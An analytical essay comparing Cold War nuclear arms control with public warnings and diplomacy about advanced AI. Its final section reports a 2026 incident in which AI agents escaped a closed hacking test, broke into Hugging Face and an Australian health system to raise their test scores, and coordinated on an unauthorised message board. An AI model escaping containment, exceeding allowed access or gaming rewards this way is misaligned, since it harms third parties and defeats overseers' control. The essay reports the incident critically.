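Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through letters that embassies translated and telegraphed. The American embassy in Moscow received Khrushchev's letter of 26 October at 4.43 p.m., and its telegram with the translation is timed at 7 p.m. By 28 October they were using the radio. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance, and Kennedy answered before the official text had reached him, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

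The first agreement after the crisis dealt with this problem. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* that set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. American leaders used this hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding the American fleet's movements.

Both governments had proposed better communications before the crisis, the Americans in April 1962 and the Soviets in July. But the Soviet proposal was an inseparable part of a plan for general disarmament that had little chance of success. In December 1962 the Americans suggested agreeing on such measures one at a time. The crisis therefore probably did not supply the idea, but it gave both sides a reason to act on it without waiting for general disarmament. The hotline made accidental war less likely, but it was not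 restraint in the strict sense, because neither government gave up anything it wanted.

Ten days before the signing, Kennedy gave his *American University Commencement* address. He said that in a total war everything both countries had built "would be destroyed in the first 24 hours", and that the two strongest powers were therefore the two in most danger. He never mentioned Cuba, but he warned nuclear powers against confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and a nuclear war. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He said this voluntary commitment was no substitute for a binding treaty. Khrushchev later called the speech the greatest by an American president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy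 of Peace Speech*.

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July 1963 and took ten days. The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October. It allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to the National Archives. It set no penalty for a breach. The main sanction was that the other parties could leave on three months' notice and start testing again. That seems to have been enough, since none of the three countries tested in the atmosphere again during the Cold War.

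The Non-Proliferation Treaty took much longer. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, nearly six years after the crisis, when Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had been out of office for almost four years. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, the treaty recognises as nuclear powers only those states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other countries made most of the sacrifice. The two superpowers agreed not to hand nuclear weapons to others and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but with no deadline.

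### Could fear have been the cause?

The timing is suggestive, because the three powers had negotiated over testing since 1958 without reaching a treaty. In August 1962 the United States and Britain formally offered a ban much like the eventual one, which also left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The American position on this had hardly changed by the following summer, so the main thing to explain is why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 the kind of ban he had refused before the crisis.

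The political scientist Michael Cohen offers a possible explanation in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017). His theory begins with the risks that leaders take when their nuclear weapons are new. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. According to NIICE's review of the book, Cohen thinks this habit draws leaders into assertive policies. Khrushchev's son recalled his father learning that the mere mention of nuclear missiles had a powerful effect. In Cohen's theory, a leader who has learned this keeps pushing until his country is in a nuclear crisis and he expects war within hours or days.

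Cohen argues that the fear felt in a nuclear crisis changes leaders. In laboratory experiments, people who have just seen frightening images, such as pictures of snakes or of the September 11 attacks, take fewer risks. The effect is strong only if they think they have some control over the source of the fear, because people who think they can't escape a danger have no reason to try. Leaders in a nuclear crisis usually think they have some control. Afterwards they avoid policies like the one that frightened them, including land grabs and ultimatums.

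Cohen insists that neither reading about nuclear war nor a healthy respect for the weapons has this effect. If he is right, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto could not have had the effect that the Cuban Missile Crisis did, however many people read it.

He compares each leader's behavior before and after the fright. The two long studies in the book cover the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1962 and Pakistan from 1998 to 2002, and he tests the theory in another chapter on Kennedy, Nixon, Mao Zedong and the Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. From 1959, Khrushchev had missiles that could reliably reach the United States. He threatened the Western position in Berlin and then put missiles in Cuba. After the crisis, he did not try to reinstall them, lived with the situation in Berlin that he had called intolerable, and made concessions on the test ban.

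In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a border island, Mao similarly feared a Soviet nuclear strike, and his government moved its leaders out of Beijing. China then agreed to measures against escalation and did not attack Soviet positions again. Cohen dates Pakistan's scare to May 2002, when Pervez Musharraf was in power and Indian and Pakistani troops had been mobilised against each other for months. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001. By 2012 they had fallen almost to their pre-1990 level, and the two governments had held secret talks on a settlement.

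Cohen considers the obvious alternatives to his explanation. He argues that the military balance barely changed when these leaders became cautious, and that stronger defences could not have stopped another attempt. Having nuclear weapons cannot by itself explain the change, because the leaders had them both before and after. Khrushchev and Mao were also at the height of their power at home during their most dangerous years, so domestic rivalry is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

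A simpler explanation for Khrushchev's later restraint is that his gamble failed. A leader has reason not to repeat a failed gamble whether or not it frightened him, and in Cuba the failure and the fear came together. Cohen's best answer is a comparison with Berlin, where Khrushchev's ultimatums also failed to drive out the Western powers. He had not expected imminent war there, and he went on to take a bigger risk. This is a good point, but it is one comparison within one man's career. It also requires historians to judge how scared someone was without looking at whether he backed down, and Cohen concedes that fear is hard to measure precisely.

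The lesson may also fade as leaders change. Cohen expects a leader's successors to be cautious because they probably lived through the same scare. That may be true of colleagues who were present when the decisions were made, but India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes again in May 2025, under leaders who had not been in charge in 2002.

Joseph Nye's explanation relies less on a single shock. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), Nye, a political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, argued that the two governments had gradually learned about nuclear weapons, and that their agreements both resulted from this learning and reinforced it. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds a better means to the same end, from complex learning, in which it sees that its aims conflict and changes its priorities.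 A government learns in the simple sense if it installs a hotline to manage the next crisis better, and in the complex sense if it decides to avoid such crises, even if that means giving up something it wanted.

Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of the deterrent forces. This seems to me a better guide to the 1960s than the idea that a single scare changed leaders' minds, because agreements were spread very unevenly across these areas. The hotline dealt with control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty with spread, but by 1968 the two governments had agreed to almost nothing on the structure of their forces.

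### Other reasons to sign

The strongest evidence against the crisis as the cause of restraint is that the same governments had earlier restrained themselves more, without a comparable crisis beforehand. From late 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped all nuclear testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union then resumed. The pause was only a voluntary commitment, so it was less firm than the 1963 test ban treaty, but it covered underground tests, which the treaty allowed.

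Public anger over fallout had been adding to the pressure for a test ban since the Castle Bravo test in 1954, and it fits the terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty better than fear of war does. A government worried mainly about war by miscalculation would more likely have started with the missiles that were ready to launch, or with Berlin.

Both powers also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, American officials had from the beginning seen a test ban as a way to do this, as well as to reduce fallout and slow Soviet weapons development. In his June speech, Kennedy called the further spread of nuclear arms one of the greatest hazards of 1963. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty slowed the spread because testing underground is much more expensive. The rivals shared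 this fear too, but it was about other countries' weapons, and acting on it protected the superpowers' own position.

China gave Khrushchev a further motive. His alliance with Mao was breaking down, and talks between the two Communist parties collapsed in Moscow the same month the test ban talks succeeded there. Mao denounced the treaty as a plot to keep China from getting the bomb. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's turn to arms control, lists relations with China, the nuclear balance and domestic politics as the alternative explanations to test any theory of learning against. The split with China is probably the hardest of these to separate from the crisis, because Mao had also mocked Khrushchev's retreat from Cuba.

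The treaty also required little sacrifice from either side. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the American arms control agency ACDA, explains that the treaty allowed underground testing because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The National Security Archive argues that the partial ban even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

But all of these motives existed before October 1962, and they had not produced a treaty by themselves. I think the crisis helps explain why the leaders reached an agreement in 1963, while fallout, the spread of the bomb and the dispute over inspections explain the treaty's terms. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise claim. The link to Cuba is weaker still for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because China's first nuclear test in 1964 had given both governments a more recent reason to act.

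### The warheads

If fear of nuclear war had made the two governments want fewer nuclear weapons, their stockpiles should have stopped growing at some point after 1962. The American stockpile stopped growing after five more years, and the Soviet one after twenty-four.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1962, the crisis | 25,540 | about 3,350 |
| 1967, the American peak | 31,255 | fewer than 10,000 |
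| 1986, the Soviet peak | about 23,300 | 40,159 |

The American figures are official, from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are outside estimates, from Kristensen and Norris for 1962 and from TIME for the later years, and the 1986 total is much less certain than its precision suggests. The increase is still clear. Between the crisis and 1986, the two stockpiles together more than doubled, and the Soviet one grew about twelvefold.

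The American warhead stockpile grew by nearly 2,600 in the fiscal year that contained the crisis, Kennedy's speech and the hotline agreement. Much of this growth must have come from earlier orders, so it is weak evidence of what Kennedy had learned. By 1970 the United States had cut its stockpile by about 5,000 warheads from the peak, but it had not yet agreed to any limit on its missiles, so a treaty did not cause that decline either. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) notes that arms control agreements have traditionally not required either side to destroy warheads. The world total fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to roughly 12,200 at the start of 2026, but most of that reduction came in the 1990s (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*), when the US-Soviet rivalry was over.

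One common reading of the Soviet build-up is that the Cuban crisis taught Soviet leaders to build more weapons rather than show restraint. On this reading, Khrushchev had to retreat because he was weaker, and his colleagues resolved that their country would never be in that position again. In 1962 the United States had more than seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and about 3,500 weapons ready to use, compared with perhaps 300 to 500 on the Soviet side. According to American accounts, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told the negotiator John McCloy soon after the crisis that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviets again.

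The remark is plausible, but it explains less than people often claim. The Soviet stockpile had already roughly doubled between 1960 and 1962, and Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to make up for a weakness that already worried him. So the build-up began before the crisis, though the crisis may well have strengthened the resolve to continue it. The crisis also discredited Khrushchev's cheaper alternative of threatening more than he could deliver.

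On this reading, the crisis could have made Soviet leaders more afraid of nuclear war and also more afraid of entering the next confrontation with a weaker arsenal than the United States. Fear of war was a reason to build a hotline and leave Berlin alone, and fear of weakness was a reason to build missiles. Soviet leaders could act on both fears because invading Cuba or running the blockade might have started a war within days, while one more warhead added almost nothing to that danger. Confrontation had become too frightening to repeat, but building more weapons remained a prisoner's dilemma because the side that stopped might have had to back down next time.

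That would explain why the agreements of the 1960s covered communication, testing and the spread of the bomb but did not limit the size of the arsenals. Kennedy saw no contradiction in this, and in the speech that opened the way to the test ban he also said that spending billions of dollars a year on weapons was "essential to keeping the peace".

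## How closely do the AI warnings resemble the Russell-Einstein Manifesto?

Five public warnings about advanced AI can be compared with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Campaign groups published an open letter and a one-sentence statement in the spring of 2023, governments issued a declaration that November, and campaigners launched two more appeals in the autumn of 2025. The five differ from the manifesto, and from one another, mainly in who signed them and how much the signatories asked for.

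### A letter with a demand

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, signed it on 29 March, according to his institute's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023).

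The think tank answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. By 31 March more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, although pranksters had added false names after the text leaked.

The demand was much more exact than anything in the manifesto. It concerned only a handful of companies, and they could have carried it out by capping the computation used in a training run, a rough measure of how powerful the resulting model will be. The argument behind it was close to an assurance game. The institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with their competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It also argued that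 six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer, so a six-month pause would not have been enough to achieve its purpose.

The institute took its precedent from biology, where scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) before the Asilomar conference of 1975 drew up rules for them. Those scientists were stopping their own work, whereas most people who signed the pause letter were asking others to stop. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and no leading laboratory adopted the pause.

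### The makers sign

The next warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of all three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two co-founders of xAI and the chief technology officer of Microsoft also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not.

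The largest difference from 1955 is that the 2023 statement was signed by people running the companies that build AI, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. None of the manifesto's eleven signatories ran a weapons programme, and no government signed it, so they could only appeal to the people who controlled the bombs. A nuclear equivalent of the 2023 statement would have needed the directors of the American weapons laboratories to sign beside Bertrand Russell. The Franck Report of 1945 is a closer precedent because seven scientists on the bomb project wrote it. But they were employees advising a government that could ignore them, whereas Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had real power over what their companies would build next.

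In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also drew on the earlier period, calling for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built an atomic bomb. By 1955 both superpowers had large weapons programmes and stockpiles to defend. A warning issued before the dangerous system exists leaves more time to prevent it, but its supporters have less evidence to show a sceptical government.

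AI developers' signatures on the warnings also made people suspicious. Sara Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. She quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract the public from data theft, energy use and biased systems.

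One answer to Goudarzi is that, as in an assurance game, a frightened company may still race if it expects its rivals to. Bender's charge is harder to dismiss, because the executives gave up very little by signing. Warning the public that a product might contribute to human extinction advertises how powerful it is, although it is also an odd way to sell the product and invites regulation. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the executives were willing to be associated with the fear, but much weaker evidence of how strongly they felt it.

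### The case for a vague sentence

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto could describe the nuclear danger in physical terms. It mentioned a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, explained how its radioactive dust would rise and then sink back to earth, and pointed to the Japanese fishermen whom such dust had already harmed. It admitted that nobody was sure of the worst outcome, but added that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

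The extinction statement contains nothing of this kind. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI complained that the signatories had given no tangible scenario for extinction and had left readers with a "generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it. The Center for AI Safety did list eight broad kinds of risk elsewhere on its website. The professor thought only the use of AI for weapons was obviously connected to extinction, and objected that its main example, chemical weapons, was already illegal.

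The organisers had a different purpose. In a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took those risks seriously. Shared fear also requires people to know that others believe the risks are serious.

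Publishing a list of worried experts was easier to justify in 2023 than in 1955. When Niels Bohr declined to sign Russell's manifesto, he objected that everybody already knew the dangers of nuclear war. In 2023, a researcher who worried about extinction from AI could not be sure that respected colleagues would take the idea seriously, so the list of names was news. A longer text with a scenario and a policy would probably have attracted fewer signatures, because people who agree that AI could be catastrophic often disagree about how the catastrophe would happen.

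But the statement created common knowledge mainly among Western experts and executives. The Chinese signatories the organisers highlighted were professors, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the internet company Baidu. One Russian researcher, Albert Efimov, also signed. An American official could learn from the list that some Chinese scientists shared the fear, but almost nothing about the Chinese government. The complaint about guidance also applies, because the sentence gives a minister no reason to prefer one policy to another. In Haas's terms, its signatories shared a belief about the danger but had no common policy.

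### What governments signed at Bletchley

Five months later, twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at a meeting in England on 1 and 2 November. They included the United States and China but not Russia. The endorsing governments agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and mentioned problems in controlling systems that did not match human intentions.

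The day before the summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists released a much stronger statement, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They warned of an "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" and wanted governments to require registration of powerful models, independent audits of developers, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines. The summit's declaration contains none of these measures. It encourages companies to be transparent in ways that suit the context, leaves each country to make its own policies, and asks governments to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach. It sets no limits or penalties, and the only future date in it is for another meeting in 2024.

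The word "catastrophic" in a declaration signed by both Washington and Beijing is more informative than "extinction" in a letter signed by several hundred individuals, so the strength of their wording is a poor basis for ranking the two texts. Scientists who sign a letter speak only for themselves and can choose strong words freely. A government that signs a declaration tells its own ministries, its companies and its rivals what it officially accepts, and other governments can quote the words back to it. The two governments' signatures are evidence that each knew the other was at least willing to acknowledge the danger in public.

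The Bletchley declaration also came close to what the manifesto had asked of governments, which was to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. In the declaration, governments acknowledged a catastrophic danger within months of the scientists' warnings. But they did not acknowledge that a race to build more powerful AI could fail to serve their purposes, which would have been the nearest equivalent.

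The agreement narrowed on the second day, when it came closer to practical measures. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies recognised the importance of working together on testing. The United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, but China did not.

### Red lines and a prohibition

The two appeals of 2025 asked for actual limits. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September, during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have endorsed it, including eleven former heads of state and ministers. Several endorsers work at companies the prohibitions would affect, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, chief information security officer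 of Anthropic. The Chinese supporters include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, two Beijing research institutes and the AI company Z.ai.

The campaign has a firm deadline but has not decided what governments should prohibit. It offers examples, such as giving AI systems control over the launch of nuclear weapons, but says that diplomats and scientists must settle the list. Leaving the list open helped unite people with very different worries, from mass surveillance to loss of control. It also postponed the hardest part of the negotiation, because two governments can both favour red lines while each wants them to restrict the other's activities.

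A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to the institute's press release, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed. According to the institute's newsletter, they include Hinton, Yao, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Americans as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

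This statement offers a clear rule and two conditions for lifting it, which is more than the manifesto did. However, it does not define how many scientists would make a consensus or specify who would judge whether one existed. It also aims to create common knowledge, this time of opposition to a rush towards superintelligence. That is more useful for restraint than common knowledge of fear, because signers have expressed a preference about what should happen.

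The table compares all five texts with the manifesto.

| Text | Makers among the signatories | Reach across rival blocs | Account of the danger | Remedy | Lasting follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | No heads of weapons programmes | Western Communists and one Pole, but no Soviet or Chinese scientists | Blast and fallout from hydrogen bombs | Peaceful settlement of disputes; giving up nuclear weapons as a first step | Pugwash, from 1957 |
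| Pause letter, March 2023 | Many executives, but not the heads of the three leading laboratories | Mostly Western | An uncontrolled race towards systems that nobody understands | A six-month halt above the level of GPT-4 | No new body |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Some Chinese professors and a Russian researcher | None beyond the word "extinction" | None | No new body |
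| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments only | The United States and China | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Cooperation and national policies | Further summits and a scientific report |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic; Z.ai | Leading Chinese scientists and institutes | A broad list, from pandemics to loss of control | An enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, with its contents undecided | A continuing campaign |
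| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Researchers at leading companies | Yao and others from China | A range of harms, up to extinction | A conditional prohibition | No new body |

The people with the most power over AI have tended to sign the texts that would constrain them least. Chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that made no demands, and governments signed a declaration that set no limits. When the pause letter and the superintelligence statement called for specific restraint, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the signatories at launch. Russell faced a similar choice and kept his text moderate to attract people with opposing politics, but he did not have to make it acceptable to weapons makers because he was not asking them to sign.

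### The nearest thing to Pugwash

The strong statement before Bletchley came from the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The group has since met in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua University, 2026).

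The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024), signed in Beijing, says that scientific and governmental coordination helped to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War and that humanity needs to coordinate again. Under its five proposed red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do any of these things.

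This group is much closer to being an epistemic community than the extinction statement's signatories are, because its members have a common policy. At Venice they added that developers should have to make a convincing case for the safety of their most capable systems, and that researchers should develop ways for states to check one another's claims. They still lack agreed tests for some of the red lines. Inspectors could establish whether a system had copied itself, but to establish whether it had unduly increased its power, they would first have to decide what counts as "undue". The Beijing statement called for work on this problem.

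In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues directly with Pugwash. He argues that only a group of "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can counter the companies and governments rushing it forward. But some members have ties to companies or governments. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* include the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun and a researcher from Anthropic. They also include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and staff of a state-affiliated research academy. These ties may make the group less independent, but they also connect it to people who can act, much as Pugwash benefited from Soviet scientists with access to the Kremlin.

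The evidence of influence is thin and comes mostly from participants. The organisers report that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing. Zhang went further at Venice. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when forming policy. He did not name a policy. Like Millionshchikov in his 1972 memorandum about Pugwash, Zhang was a leading participant vouching for his own forum.

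Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, reports that Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and a vice minister of science and technology around the time of the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025. The official accounts confirm that they discussed AI safety but don't specify which dangers. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework for developers with red lines and early-warning indicators for deception, self-replication and other dangers. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which had proposed red lines with early-warning thresholds.

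The laboratory may well have taken an idea from the dialogue, but it could also have taken it from Western companies, which had published frameworks with similar thresholds. The laboratory's framework is also only guidance for developers. To show that IDAIS had changed government policy, a historian would need evidence like the record on missile defence, where Soviet scientists changed their position before their government did. That took more than eight years, and IDAIS has existed for only three.

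Other bodies share parts of Pugwash's role. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific assessment, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Such a report can give rival governments a common account of the evidence, but they cannot use it to try out proposals in private. Unofficial visits come closer to providing that opportunity. In April 2026, a group from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control, as it described in *Ahead of Beijing*.

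In London that month, IDAIS addressed a danger on which the two governments might agree more easily. The participants warned that people with very limited resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked the United States and China in particular to treat this as a common threat. They also wanted a legal compact requiring developers to test models with dangerous cyber capabilities and delay their release where necessary (full text of the declaration, Tsinghua University, 2026). The superpowers had a similar common interest in 1968, when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, almost four years before they signed the ABM Treaty.

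## Has AI had a shock comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis?

If Cohen is right that leaders learn caution only from a crisis, the open letters of 2023 and 2025 could not have made them cautious about AI in the way the Cuban crisis made them cautious about nuclear weapons. In 2026 the AI industry had something closer to a crisis. Siobhan Kennedy wrote in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that many people were drawing the parallel, and suggested the name "Bay of Bots".

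### The breach and the warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a closed test of how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Without being told to, AI agents escaped the test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they were looking for material that would help them score higher on the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, having already reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

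The immediate damage was limited, but later details made the incident look stranger. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with an outside contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models, in trying to solve hard tasks, had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend.

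By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The Australian government revealed that OpenAI agents had also broken into its healthcare system in June and come close to private medical records. Siobhan Kennedy reports that OpenAI discovered this breach only in August and told the government in September.

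Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks by their models, though they had given those models internet access, deliberately or by mistake (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). People inside OpenAI were less surprised than the public. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

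On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post drew 104 million views and that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is a more credible signal of concern than signing a statement, because it requires a greater sacrifice. Joseph Rotblat sent a similar signal when he left the Manhattan Project, though far fewer people heard about it at the time.

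The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. Christiano had previously led alignment work at OpenAI and then AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said these numbers were his beliefs rather than the output of a model.

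Christiano thinks that within six months of AI research being fully automated, recursive self-improvement could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade, and that the result would be superintelligence. But companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to evade human control when that earns more reward. Christiano took the recent incidents as evidence that this danger is more than theoretical. If companies build superintelligence without much better methods of alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

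In mid-November he raised his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover in the next year to about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that the labs should pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### What changed Amodei's mind

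Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He compared studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time would be useful now, because researchers can see in current models how training goes wrong, and that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

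Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He admitted that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but argued that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could have been catastrophic. He based his warning about a takeover of the internet on this argument, and thought such a takeover could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

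His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

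ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the international agreements that Amodei proposed, from easiest to hardest:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei argued that a country that slowed from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage and might gain much safety. He compared this to Cold War treaties, in which "capping the number of missiles limited the potential for destruction" while each country kept its deterrent.

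The comparison is weaker than it looks. A country with enough missiles to retaliate can accept a cap on their number even if its rival has more. A speed limit only slows the growth of AI capabilities, so the potential for destruction keeps rising, and nobody has shown that a country behind in AI would have anything like a secure deterrent. If both sides slowed down equally, the leader would probably keep its lead, which makes the proposal more attractive to Washington than to Beijing. The superpowers were also slow to act, first capping their missile launchers in 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban crisis.

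### Nine hours of agreement

Three rivals endorsed the essay the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

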